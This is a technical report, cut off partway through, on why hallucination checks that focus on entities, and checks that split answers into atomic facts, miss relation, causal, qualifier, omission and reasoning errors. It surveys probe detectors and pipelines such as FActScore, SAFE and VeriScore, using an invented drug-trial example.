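# Hallucinations that entity-focused factuality checks miss

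## The kinds of factual error, and what it means to check for them

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting which fragment of a word should come next. People use these models to draft medical notes, summarise documents and answer questions. Some of what the models write is false, which researchers call hallucination. Many tools that look for hallucinations check the names, dates, numbers and citations in a text, or split the text into short statements and check each one alone. A text can pass either kind of check and still mislead, because a connection between two correct items is wrong or because the text leaves out a fact the reader needed. An error that gets past a check counts as missed for that check, even though a different check might catch it.

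### False compared with what?

Researchers disagree about what the word "hallucination" covers, as *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) documents. According to the history in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), the term first meant a machine translation unrelated to the original sentence. Summarization researchers then applied it to any part of a summary that the source document did not support, even if it was true. Later work extended it to statements that are wrong about the world.

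The same sentence can meet one of these standards and fail another. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that is given a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. This reply is correct about the world, but it counts as a hallucination when checked against the passage.

Checking a text against a source is the narrower task, because the checker only has to decide whether one document, such as an article, transcript or trial report, supports the text. Checking against the world means finding the evidence first. In practice that evidence also comes from documents, but they form a larger and less tidy source that somebody has to choose. For example, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) tested biographies with *FACTSCORE*, a widely used method for scoring long answers, by checking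 only whether Wikipedia supported each statement.

A third standard comes from *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), which reserves "hallucination" for text that conflicts with the model's input or its training data, and uses "factuality" for agreement with the world. A model whose training data ended in September 2023 might, after the Paris games, still name Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. Under this definition, the answer is factually wrong but not a hallucination.

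For comparing checks, it is more useful to define hallucination broadly, as content a language model states that is false, or unsupported by its source or by available evidence. Kim and colleagues would limit the term to errors that the model states with confidence, since an answer beginning "I am not sure" at least warns the reader. Most of the errors that matter in this report would also fit the narrower definition, because models state them without hedging.

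### Entities, claims and atomic facts

An entity is a named or countable item in a text, such as a person, a place, a date, a number or a citation. An entity-level check can mark "2021" or "Drug B" as right or wrong, but not the sentence around it. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) chose to check entities partly because an entity has a clear beginning and end in the text, so a detector can flag it while the model is still generating text.

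A factual claim is a whole statement that evidence could show to be true or false. The instructions for extracting claims in *VeriFact* (2025), a system that checks clinical text against patient records, require each claim to have a subject, an object and a predicate that relates them. In "Drug A replaced Drug B", the subject and object are entities, and both can be correct while the predicate, "replaced", is wrong.

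Sentences often make several claims at once, so many checkers split them into atomic facts, which are short statements that each carry one piece of information. They then look for evidence on each fact and judge it separately, a method known as decompose-then-verify. How finely to split a sentence is partly subjective. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban". This can be split into one claim for each state, then further into "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". There is no natural stopping point, and each further split adds another fact that is easy to get right.

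### An invented example

The trial, the drugs and the guideline in this example are all invented. Suppose a model receives the following source note about a treatment for hypertension, or high blood pressure:

> In a 2021 trial, 400 adults with mild hypertension took either Drug A or a placebo for 12 weeks. At the end, blood pressure was 8 points lower on Drug A than on placebo. Among the patients on Drug A, kidney function was better in those who also exercised. The treatment guideline now recommends adding Drug A to Drug B. Taking Drug A with lithium is dangerous.

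A user asks what the note shows, and the model answers:

> In a 2021 trial of 400 adults, Drug A lowered blood pressure by 8 points more than placebo over 12 weeks. It also improved kidney function. The drug works in everyone with hypertension, and it has replaced Drug B in the guideline. Strokes will therefore fall.

The year, the number of patients, the length of the trial, the 8 points and the names of both drugs are all correct, so a checker that looked up each of them would flag nothing. But a doctor who relied on the answer might take patients off Drug B, and a patient on lithium might start a dangerous combination.

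### Five kinds of missed error

The word "replaced" is a relation error, a false statement of how real entities are connected. The guideline puts the two drugs side by side, but in the answer one replaces the other. Swapping roles is also a relation error. "The company sued the regulator" and "the regulator sued the company" contain the same entities, but at most one of them describes the case correctly.

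The sentence about kidney function has a false causal link. Every patient in that comparison was taking Drug A, so the drug cannot explain why some did better than others. Exercise might explain it, or the healthier patients may have been the ones who felt able to exercise. A temporal link is false when real events appear in the wrong order, which often suggests a wrong cause. For example, an answer that put the guideline's new advice before the trial would make the trial look like confirmation of settled practice. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) presents a typology of summary errors that separates faulty links between statements from wrong relations.

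"Everyone with hypertension" is an error of quantifiers and qualifiers. A quantifier is a word such as "all", "most" or "some" that fixes how many cases a statement covers. A qualifier limits a fact to a time, place or population, or states its exceptions. The trial enrolled adults with mild hypertension, but the answer extends the result to severe cases and to children. A checker should also preserve words of doubt. Liu and colleagues warn against collapsing "X is likely true" into "X is true" when extracting claims, since the second is stronger and needs stronger evidence.

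The answer also lacks the lithium warning. This is an error of omission, which leaves out something needed, as opposed to an error of commission, which states or recommends something wrong. A checker that works through the answer sentence by sentence misses the omission because no sentence is about lithium.

The last sentence contains a flawed reasoning step. The trial measured blood pressure over 12 weeks and did not count strokes, so the results in the answer are not enough to support the prediction. The prediction may well come true, because high blood pressure is a cause of stroke, and a checker with access to the wider medical literature might find support for it. But checking a reasoning step means asking whether the premises support the conclusion, and a step can be flawed even when its conclusion is true.

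These kinds overlap. A cause is one sort of relation, and dropping the word "mild" is also an omission. A workable rule for separating qualifier errors from omissions is to call the error one of qualifiers if the missing words make a remaining sentence false, and an omission if every remaining sentence could be true as it stands. The lithium warning is a close case because the answer says the drug works in "everyone". But a drug can lower the blood pressure of a person it also endangers, so the missing warning does not by itself make that sentence false.

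### Precision, recall and the case for counting omissions

Two measures describe how good a text is. Factual precision is the share of the facts stated in a text that evidence supports. Factual recall is the share of the facts a good answer should contain that the text does contain. In the form that Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) use in *Beyond Precision*:

- factual precision = supported facts in the text ÷ all facts in the text
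- factual recall = needed facts that the text covers ÷ all needed facts

Suppose a good answer to a question needs 20 facts, and a model gives 10, of which 9 have support and belong to the 20. Its precision is 90 per cent and its recall is 45 per cent. If the model keeps only its three safest facts, precision rises to 100 per cent and recall falls to 15 per cent. Judged by precision alone, the answer has improved. Min and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures only precision and that a model may score higher by writing fewer facts. Their example is a short biography of Mary I of England that has high precision but doesn't explain how she got back into the line of succession and became queen.

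Recall is harder to compute than precision because its denominator is a list of facts that someone has to draw up, and people can reasonably disagree about what belongs on it. The denominator of precision comes from the text itself, once someone has decided how to split it. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (Dejl, Barry and colleagues, 2025) makes the problem manageable by counting the relevant facts in a fixed collection of documents. Facts also differ in importance. If they all weigh the same, an answer loses as much for leaving out the length of the Drug A trial as for leaving out the lithium warning. Jafari and colleagues therefore also compute a version of recall that weights each fact by its relevance to the question and its centrality to the topic.

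Many definitions of hallucination leave out omissions. Liu and colleagues formally define an output as hallucinated if and only if at least one claim in it is false according to the chosen reference. A missing warning is not a claim, so leaving one out does not count as a hallucination under this definition. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, which compares models that write instructions for patients leaving hospital, treats omission and hallucination as separate types of error. Some working checkers do not count omissions as errors at all. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) prints the instructions for a checker of AI-written clinical notes that was already in production use, which include the line "Omissions are NOT errors".

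There is a decent reason to exclude omissions. Every summary leaves things out, so a checker that flagged each absent detail would flag every summary. An omission is an error only if the reader needed the missing information. The study of discharge instructions defines omissions this way, counting only missing information that is clinically important and necessary for safe and effective care. Deciding what meets that definition takes judgement, and two judges may decide differently.

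It is still worth applying, because the harm to a reader does not depend on how the error came about. A patient who takes Drug A with lithium is in the same danger whether the combination was listed as safe or left out of the answer. Dejl and colleagues argue that omissions in sensitive fields can do harm comparable to that of false statements. A precision score can also fail to reflect an omission at all, as with the three-fact answer above. For both reasons, the term "missed error" includes omissions, even where "hallucination" does not.

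### Measuring a detector

Other figures describe how well a detector finds errors. A detector typically gives each item a score for how suspicious it looks. For example, given two false statements and three true ones, it might score the false ones 0.9 and 0.4, and the true ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

To get alarms out of these scores, someone has to set a threshold. At 0.5 the detector flags the statements that scored 0.9 and 0.6. It has caught one of the two false statements, so its recall is 50 per cent. It has also flagged one of the three true ones, which makes its false positive rate 33 per cent. If the threshold drops to 0.35, recall goes up to 100 per cent and the false positive rate stays where it was. At 0.7 there are no false alarms, but recall is back to 50 per cent. (This recall is the share of errors that a detector catches. Factual recall is the share of needed facts that a text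 contains.)

AUC, or "area under the curve", summarizes performance across all thresholds. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. AUC equals the chance that a random bad item scores higher than a random good one, with ties counting as half. The five statements make six pairs of one false and one true statement. The false statement scores higher in all but one pair, where it scores 0.4 and the true statement scores 0.6, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

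A detector with a respectable AUC can still raise many false alarms when errors are rare. If 50 of 1,000 statements are false, a detector with a recall of 70 per cent and a false positive rate of 10 per cent catches 35 of the false statements but also flags 95 true ones, so nearly three-quarters of its alarms are false.

All these figures also depend on which errors the answer key includes. Obeso and colleagues calculate AUC for long answers over individual entities, which suits a detector they built to find invented ones. If the key listed only entities, the Drug A answer would count as having no errors, and a detector that failed to flag it would not score lower. An AUC of 0.9 on such a test is evidence of how well the detector finds errors in names, dates and numbers, but very little evidence of whether it would flag "replaced".

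## How entity-level checks work and where they stop

Entities are easy to check because anyone with a search engine can look them up. For example, a reader can search for a court case to see whether it exists, or find a person's year of birth in a reference work. Deciding whether one event caused another usually takes more reading.

Entities are also easier to check because they have clear boundaries. A name or date is a short, unbroken run of tokens, the words or word fragments in which a language model writes. To check a claim, a checker has to wait for the sentence to end and then rewrite the claim as a separate statement, which no longer shows which of the original tokens were wrong. Obeso and colleagues point out that this also takes a lot of computation, since a single sentence can turn into tens of claims, each needing several searches and model calls. They wanted a detector that needs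 little enough computation to run while the model is still writing.

Proponents of entity-level checks argue that these checks still catch most of the errors that matter, because a wrong claim typically contains a fabricated or misused entity. This argument depends heavily on what counts as "misused". If a biography says that someone born in Lyon was born in Paris, the city is real, but a checker can still mark "Paris" as the error. If an answer says that Drug A has replaced Drug B when the guideline recommends both, it is harder to choose an entity to mark, because the error is in "has replaced".

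### Earlier methods

Summarization researchers had already tried checking facts by asking questions. In the method that Wang, Cho and Lewis published in 2020, a program picks a name or noun phrase from a summary, and a model writes a question whose answer is that phrase. Another model then answers the question twice, once from the summary and once from the source document. If the answers differ, the summary gets a lower score.

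Question-based checks can catch some relation errors. If a summary says the company sued the regulator when the regulator sued the company, the question "Who sued the regulator?" will get different answers from the summary and the source. But these checks only find errors that their questions cover, and Pagnoni and colleagues found that metrics of this type miss errors in how sentences connect. A later method, QASemConsistency, builds its questions from the grammatical roles in a sentence, such as who did what to whom, so each question-answer pair states one checkable fact.

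Neither method marks the wrong words in the original text. To fill that gap, *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) introduces HalluEntity, a dataset of 157 biographies written by ChatGPT and split into 18,785 labelled units. The paper calls these units entities, but they include phrases such as "strategic thinking" and even prepositions.

The labels come from atomic facts that had already been checked. In one biography, "He was born on March 9, 1941" was true and "He was born in Ramos Mejia" was false, so the date got a good label and the town a bad one. Ramos Mejía is a real town in Argentina, and the error was saying this man was born there. So an entity label can record a relation error if one entity is clearly out of place.

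Yeh and colleagues then tested whether a model's uncertainty about each token could identify the hallucinated units. With Llama-3-8B, the simplest score, based on the probability the model assigned to each token, had an AUC of only 0.57. The best score, Focus, had an AUC of 0.78. It considers only keywords and carries uncertainty from earlier tokens over to later ones. At its best threshold, it flagged 66 per cent of the hallucinated units, but only 38 per cent of the units it flagged were hallucinated.

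HalluEntity is still a difficult dataset. *Enoki* (2026) describes a system that extracts facts, aligns them with the words of the answer and verifies them explicitly. Its best version had an AUC of 0.80, and GPT-5.2, prompted to find the errors directly, had 0.78.

### Labelling entities in long answers

Obeso and colleagues needed far more labelled text than 157 biographies. They started with LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts for factual answers, and added about ten times as many prompts on specialised topics, famous people, research literature and court cases. Each prompt ended with a request for as many specific names, numbers, dates and places as possible, so the answers are probably denser in entities than most text people ask a model to write.

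Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, copied out each entity in an answer, searched the web for evidence and labelled the entity "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The last two labels both counted as hallucinations. Entities that could not be matched to the exact words of the answer were discarded, since the model sometimes made up text that was not there.

The labelling instructions require each entity to exist and to be correct in the context of its sentence, so a real judge named in the wrong case should get a bad label. But they also require the model to copy out only the entity, so a verb that connects two entities would normally go unlabelled.

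To check the labels, a person independently labelled 50 entities and agreed with the labelling model on 84 per cent of them. In a larger test, a model rephrased passages from Wikipedia and inserted known errors, such as wrong dates, misattributed quotes and wrong figures. Across 100 passages, the labelling model caught 729 of the 904 planted errors, a recall of 80.6 per cent. It wrongly flagged 15.8 per cent of the entities it picked out from unaltered text.

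The labelling model missed 175 planted errors because it never selected them for checking. Whenever it did select a span of text that overlapped a planted error, it gave that span the right label, all 729 times. Wrong dates and figures are easy to select, but a checker looking for entities would probably select a wrong "because" much less often.

### Training the probe

As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state, which represents the token in its context. A probe is a small classifier that reads hidden states. The simplest version here is a linear probe, which multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

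pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b)

Here hᵢ is the hidden state for token i, from a layer about 95 per cent of the way through the model. The probe learns the weights w and the constant b in training. The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so pᵢ is the estimated probability that token i belongs to a hallucinated entity. The model computes its hidden states anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. It also does not need to search the web.

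A stronger version adds LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights inside the model that are trained together with the probe. Unlike a linear probe, the adapters can change what the model writes, so training included a penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions. With a suitable penalty, Llama-3.1-8B kept its general performance and the detector lost almost no accuracy.

The labels apply to whole entities, but the probe scores individual tokens. One solution is to label every token in a hallucinated entity 1 and all other tokens 0, then penalise each token's score p separately. The penalty is binary cross-entropy (BCE), which equals −log p if the label is 1 and −log(1 − p) if it is 0.

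This can punish a probe for being precise. Suppose the span "born in 2002" is wrong only in its last token, "02", and the probe gives its four tokens scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The probe has found the error, but the token-by-token penalties add up to about 6.3, mostly because of the low scores on the harmless words. If only the highest score in the span counts, the penalty is −log 0.9, or about 0.1. The full loss combines both approaches:

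L = (1 − ω) × Σᵢ aᵢ BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω × Σₛ BCE(yₛ, max pᵢ for i in s)

The first sum runs over every token i in the answer, where yᵢ is the token's label and aᵢ is 10 inside a labelled span and 1 elsewhere. The second runs over the labelled spans s and uses only the highest-scoring token in each. During training ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe gets feedback on every token early on and later learns to focus on the most informative one in each span.

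The first sum treats words outside the labelled spans as correct. If an answer uses "replaced" where "joined" would be correct, and the labelling model has not marked that word, early training pushes the word's score down slightly. This effect fades as ω rises, but no part of the loss pushes the score up.

### How well the probes find bad entities

For testing, each entity gets the highest score among its tokens, and the AUC is computed from these scores. The main comparison is with semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. The model continues the text from just before an entity ten times, and continuations that mean the same thing are grouped together. If a fraction p(c) of the continuations falls into group c, the semantic entropy is −Σ p(c) log p(c). It is zero if all ten agree, even on a false date, and about 0.61 if seven give one date and three give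 another.

These are the AUCs for Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta:

| Method | LongFact (long answers) | HealthBench (medical answers) | TriviaQA (short answers) | MATH (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The LongFact column covers answers to 1,000 prompts held out of training. At a false positive rate of 10 per cent, the LoRA probe caught 72 per cent of the hallucinated entities, compared with 65 per cent for the linear probe and 39 per cent for semantic entropy. The medical result is encouraging because the probes were not trained on HealthBench. The labels for both sets of long answers come from the process that missed about a fifth of the planted errors, so these figures measure agreement with imperfect labels.

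Probes do not always beat simpler scores. On TriviaQA, the linear probe for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.92, while plain uncertainty about the next token had 0.94. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that simple measures of a model's confidence in its output beat probes in every model it tested with more than 410 million parameters. The evidence for probes is strongest on long answers, which mix correct and incorrect details. Obeso and colleagues also asked the models whether their own sentences contained hallucinations. This worked fairly well on short answers but gave AUCs of only 0.58 to 0.68 on long ones.

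### When every entity is real

Obeso and colleagues acknowledge the main limit of their method, which is that many factual errors are false claims about how real entities are related, so there is no single hallucinated entity to detect. They add that the method does not explicitly target reasoning errors or contradictions of a source document.

In practice, the labels are broader than this suggests. Half of the labelled spans in one test set are at most five tokens long, but some are much longer. A random sample of 50 includes a phrase about a treaty that the Senate in Washington never ratified, supposedly because Senator Henry Jackson opposed it. The Senate and the senator are both real, so a checker would need to verify whether the Senate refused to ratify the treaty and whether his opposition was the reason. According to the paper, the labelling model often marked a whole phrase like this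 when it could not attribute an error to one entity, even though it was instructed to mark only the entity.

So the probes did train on some relations, including some causal links. But long spans are a minority, and their presence does not show what share of all relation errors the labelling model caught. Measuring that share would require planting relation errors among real entities and counting how many the model caught. The planted test included misattributed quotes, which are relation errors, but the paper reports only overall recall.

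### What the mathematics result means

The results on MATH, a set of competition problems, are the best evidence that the probes detect more than bad entities. Mathematical solutions have no names or dates to check, and the probes were not trained on them. The LoRA probes still had AUCs of about 0.88 for both Llama models.

This test differed from the one on long answers. Each solution received a single score, the highest of any token in it, and a language model judged whether the final answer was correct. The AUC of 0.88 therefore measures how well the scores separate solutions with wrong final answers from those with right ones. The highest-scoring token may be nowhere near the mistake. A solution that reached the right answer through a flawed step counted as correct, so flagging that step would have counted against the probe.

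The score might also reflect difficulty. A model's state may be recognisably different on hard problems, whatever kind of error it then makes. Semantic entropy, which only measures disagreement between final answers, reached 0.85 on the same test for Llama-3.1-8B, slightly higher than the linear probe. Harder problems also tend to need longer solutions, which have more chances to contain one high-scoring token. The paper concludes only that the probes may pick up a broader signal of correctness, and that this needs further study.

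Even a broad signal like this would help decide which answers a person should review. But it would not show which step was wrong, and it might not detect a false statement that the model produces easily. If the false claim that one drug replaced another appeared often in the training data, the model may repeat it without any sign of difficulty.

### Stopping the model in mid-answer

Because the probe runs while the model is writing, it can also stop an answer before the user sees it. In a test on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the system abandoned an answer whenever any token scored above a threshold and replaced it with a statement that it did not know.

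With a threshold of 0.5, the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B on the questions it attempted rose from 27.9 to 50.4 per cent. But the share of questions it attempted fell from 76.1 to 19.1 per cent. Out of 1,000 questions, that means the following:

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the probe | 212 | 549 | 239 |
| With the probe | 96 | 95 | 809 |

The system avoided more than 80 per cent of the wrong answers but also lost over half of the right ones. By the same calculation, Qwen-2.5-7B lost about 70 per cent of the right answers. The authors call the trade-off impractical where users expect both accurate and helpful answers. It could still suit a setting where a wrong answer is much worse than none. These conditions also favour an entity probe, because the answer to a short factual question is usually a single name, date or number.

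### From entities to claims

Some later work improves the probe but keeps the entity labels, so the probe is still trained to detect only bad entities. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, replaced the linear probe with a small neural network, which can learn more complicated patterns in the hidden states. On long answers from Qwen2.5-7B, they report an AUC of 0.953, compared with 0.902 for a linear probe. However, their table gives the same figures for accuracy as for AUC, so at least one set is very likely wrong. Recall at a 10 per cent false positive rate rose only from 69 to 70 per cent.

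*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) describes probes that give a single verdict on the whole answer, either before or after the model writes it. If the training labels count wrong relations as errors, such a probe could learn to respond to them, but readers could not tell from its verdict which sentence to distrust.

Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, tried to find where each hallucinated stretch of text begins and how far it continues. They used three small models, with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. Beginnings were hard to find, partly because so few tokens are beginnings (57 of 11,914 in one test set). For the two smallest models, the most precise detectors were right about 41 and 54 per cent of the time when they marked a beginning, and they found at most 30 per cent of the beginnings. Gupta and Buscaldi also had one model read another's text, and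 found that the reading model's hidden states could reveal these beginnings at least as well as the writing model's. A separate model could therefore do the monitoring, as Obeso and colleagues had also found for entities.

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, is the most direct extension of entity-level checks to claims. It keeps the word "entity" but uses it for any specific assertion that could be false. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted nearly 5 million such items from about 77,000 long answers, with instructions to take too many rather than too few. It then checked each item twice using web search. An item counted as supported only if it was real and the answer used it correctly in context, and as unresolved if the two checks disagreed. About 23 per cent of the items were not supported.

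Assertions have no obvious boundaries, so the method uses two trained probes. The first predicts whether each token belongs to the same item as the token before it, which divides the text into items as the model writes. The second reads the hidden states across a whole item and estimates the probability that the item is false. A wrong verb can affect this estimate even if the names on both sides are correct. If the text leaves out a warning, there are still no tokens for either probe to read.

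With item boundaries supplied by Gemini, the second probe had an AUC of 0.94. In live use, it had to rely on boundaries from the first probe, and the model it was reading had since been trained further. At the chosen threshold, 85 per cent of the items it flagged were false, but it caught only 56 per cent of all false items. AUC and recall are different measures, so the gap between these 0.94 and 56 per cent figures does not by itself show that performance fell.

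The items also include ordinary names, dates and numbers, and the overall figures do not separate these from claims about how things are related. A probe could do well on dates, poorly on relations, and still have a high AUC. *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, avoids this by reporting accuracy separately for entity errors, relation errors and errors that affect a whole sentence. Relation errors were harder to detect in dialogue summaries than in answers to questions, because the wrong relation was often embedded in a longer account.

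## How atomic-fact scoring works, and what each stage loses

Decompose-then-verify checks whole statements, so it can catch errors that a check on names and dates would miss, such as a false claim that "Drug A has replaced Drug B". A program splits the answer into facts, rewrites each fact so that it makes sense on its own, looks for evidence, decides whether the evidence supports the fact, and averages the verdicts into a score. But an error can disappear at any of these five stages.

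### FActScore and its three assumptions

Min and colleagues created FActScore because a single verdict on a sentence is often too crude. In their 2023 tests, ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40 per cent of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Their score for an answer is the share of its atomic facts that a chosen source supports:

f(y) = (1 ÷ |A|) × Σₐ I[C supports a]

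Here y is the answer, A is the list of its atomic facts, |A| is the number of facts, and C is the source. The term I[C supports a] is 1 if the source supports fact a and 0 otherwise. A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over only the prompts it answers, so a model that does worse on obscure people can raise its score by refusing to write about them. ChatGPT's score fell from about 80 per cent for the best-known people to 16 per cent for the least known.

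The score rests on three assumptions:

- Whether the source supports a fact is beyond debate.
- Every fact is equally important.
- The texts in the source do not conflict or overlap.

Min and colleagues tested biographies against Wikipedia because this pairing meets all three assumptions reasonably well. Even so, they found a Wikipedia page that said a film had won its producer several debut awards, although a table listed only one. The assumptions are much less realistic for medical advice. Doctors can disagree about whether a trial shows that a drug "works", guidelines can conflict, and some facts, such as the lithium warning, matter far more than others.

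In the original study, people checked the biographies by hand. InstructGPT scored 42.5 per cent, ChatGPT 58.3 per cent and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5 per cent. These scores are now out of date, but researchers still use the method.

### Splitting the answer

According to Lage and Ostermann's *OpenFActScore* (2025), the original program first uses simple text processing to cut the answer into sentences. For each sentence, it finds similar ones that people have already split by hand into short statements. A language model then follows these examples to split the new sentence.

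Splitting a sentence into atomic facts can lose the connection between them. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives the example of a sentence saying that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the best martial artists in the world. A splitter can extract the victory and the reputation as separate facts. Both could be true even if the victory did nothing for his reputation, so verifying them does not verify "solidified".

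Some sentences have no useful shorter form. Song and colleagues give another example, the claim that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct rather than political disagreements. Shortening this to "Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent" leaves out what the precedent was.

Connections between sentences are even easier to lose, because most splitters work on one sentence at a time. In the Drug A answer, "therefore" refers back to results in earlier sentences, but a splitter that extracts "Strokes will fall" drops that word. The order of the facts also doesn't affect the score, so a text that puts true events in a misleading order scores the same as one that puts them in the right order.

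A splitter can also produce too many facts. SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (Wei and colleagues, 2024), uses FActScore's splitting instructions but checks facts with Google Search. Song and colleagues found that SAFE split one description of Longwood House into four overlapping claims: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world. If the description is right, it counts as four correct facts.

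In *FaStfact*, Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025) reviewed SAFE's output for one 19-sentence answer and found problems with 39 of the 57 claims. Some repeated each other, and some were too vague to check. SAFE also missed claims it should have extracted, including one that spanned several sentences, which a sentence-by-sentence splitter cannot extract. One answer cannot establish how often these problems occur.

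### Putting the context back

No one can check a fact such as "He was a director" without knowing who "he" is. The next stage, decontextualisation, uses the surrounding text to rewrite each fact as a statement that can stand alone.

Replacing the pronoun with a name may not be enough. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) argues that facts can be "too atomic". Its example is a claim that the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. If the claim contains only her name, a page about a different Ann Jansson could appear to confirm it. Metropolitansky and Larson describe a similar problem with the sentence "Miller has been described as the architect of Trump's controversial immigration policies". If it is shortened to "Miller has been described as an architect", a page about a John Miller who designs buildings could support it.

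Adding context to a true claim can make it false. *DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) gives an example in which "He was a director" becomes "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director". Tarantino is a director, but he wasn't one in the 1930s, so the rewritten claim is false. An "unsupported" verdict on the whole claim does not show which part is wrong, and the original fact loses credit for an error in the added context.

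So small facts can lose context they need, while larger claims can hide which part is wrong. The main methods handle this trade-off differently:

- **SAFE** keeps facts small. It replaces pronouns and other vague references, then removes facts that it judges irrelevant to the question. Song and colleagues found that this last step also removes facts worth checking.
- **VeriScore** extracts larger claims. Each describes one event or state with all the modifiers needed to identify it, such as "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California". A wrong year makes the whole claim fail.
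- **Molecular Facts** adds as little as possible. A model first considers whether the main name could refer to more than one person or thing. If so, it adds a detail that tells them apart, such as a profession.
- **DnDScore** gives the verifier both versions. The verifier judges the small fact and uses the rewritten one only as context.
- **Claimify**, which Metropolitansky and Larson developed, removes opinions and other content that nobody could verify, then looks for ambiguity. If the surrounding text does not settle what a sentence means, Claimify discards the sentence. Otherwise it splits the sentence and puts any context that it has inferred in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

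*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) keeps the parts of a larger claim separate by attaching qualifiers, such as dates, to a core fact and scoring each one individually.

Gunjal and Durrett tested how much added context helps a verifier, using 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name with somebody else. The verifier rejected only 22.4 per cent of the unsupported claims when they were written as plain atomic facts, and 38.8 per cent when they were written as molecular facts, so most still passed. In a separate test of two simpler methods of rewriting claims to add context, between 1.7 and 9.6 per cent of claims gained unnecessary information, which could make an error harder to locate.

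The choice of method can substantially change a score. Wanner and colleagues scored the same biographies, written by 12 language models, in several ways. The average FActScore was 33.0 per cent with splitting alone and reached 47.7 per cent when they also added context. The average DnDScore ranged from 41.5 to 61.5 per cent, depending on how they split and rewrote the facts.

Metropolitansky and Larson compared four methods on answers from Microsoft Copilot. In the table, DnD is the splitting and rewriting step from DnDScore. The last column shows how often a claim's verdict, based on evidence from Google Search, changed when they added as much context as possible.

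| Method | Claims that follow from the answer | Checkable information covered by the claims | Claims whose verdict changed with more context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 11.5% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 11.9% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 12.5% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 13.0% |

VeriScore's claims were almost always faithful to the answer, but they left out 44 per cent of the checkable information. No later stage examines what was left out, so errors there can't lower the score. For every method, roughly one verdict in eight also depended on how much context the claim included. Claimify's own developers made the comparison using a single dataset, so the small differences in the last column are weak evidence that Claimify is better.

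### Looking for evidence

The retrieval stage takes a rewritten fact and returns passages that might confirm or contradict it. FActScore searches a copy of Wikipedia and keeps the five most relevant passages. In the version of SAFE's search that Metropolitansky and Larson replicated, a language model writes five queries for each claim, refining them as results come in, and keeps the top three results for each query. VeriScore searches Google for the claim and collects up to ten results.

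VeriScore reads the short snippets that Google displays, not the pages they link to. Wan and colleagues estimate that a snippet contains only 20 to 40 tokens. This may be enough to confirm a date of birth, but an argument that one event caused another often takes several paragraphs.

Song and colleagues describe a claim that people in Japan encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. The search results did not mention the era and stuffed tigers together, so the claim counted as unsupported, though the right history book might have settled whether it was true.

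Human annotators compared 320 claims with their search results. The results supported 55 per cent of the claims and contradicted only 2.8 per cent. For another 40 per cent, the results did not settle some part of the claim or the connection between its parts. The remaining 2.2 per cent had conflicting evidence.

VeriScore puts all claims except the supported ones into a single "unsupported" category. This makes sense for a cautious score, but a false causal claim can get the same verdict as a true one that is hard to look up. A user who sees many unsupported causal claims cannot tell whether the model is making them up or the search is failing.

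### Reaching a verdict

A language model then decides whether the evidence supports the fact. In FActScore, the model receives the passages, the fact and the question "True or False?". The program takes whichever of the two words appears first in the reply as the verdict.

The verifier can accept a fact just because the passage sounds similar. For instance, the Drug A note contains the words "kidney function was better" in a sentence about patients taking Drug A. A verifier might accept this as support for "Drug A improved kidney function", although the note compares patients who exercised with those who did not. When Min and colleagues used ChatGPT as the verifier in 2023, most of its mistakes were accepting facts that the source did not support.

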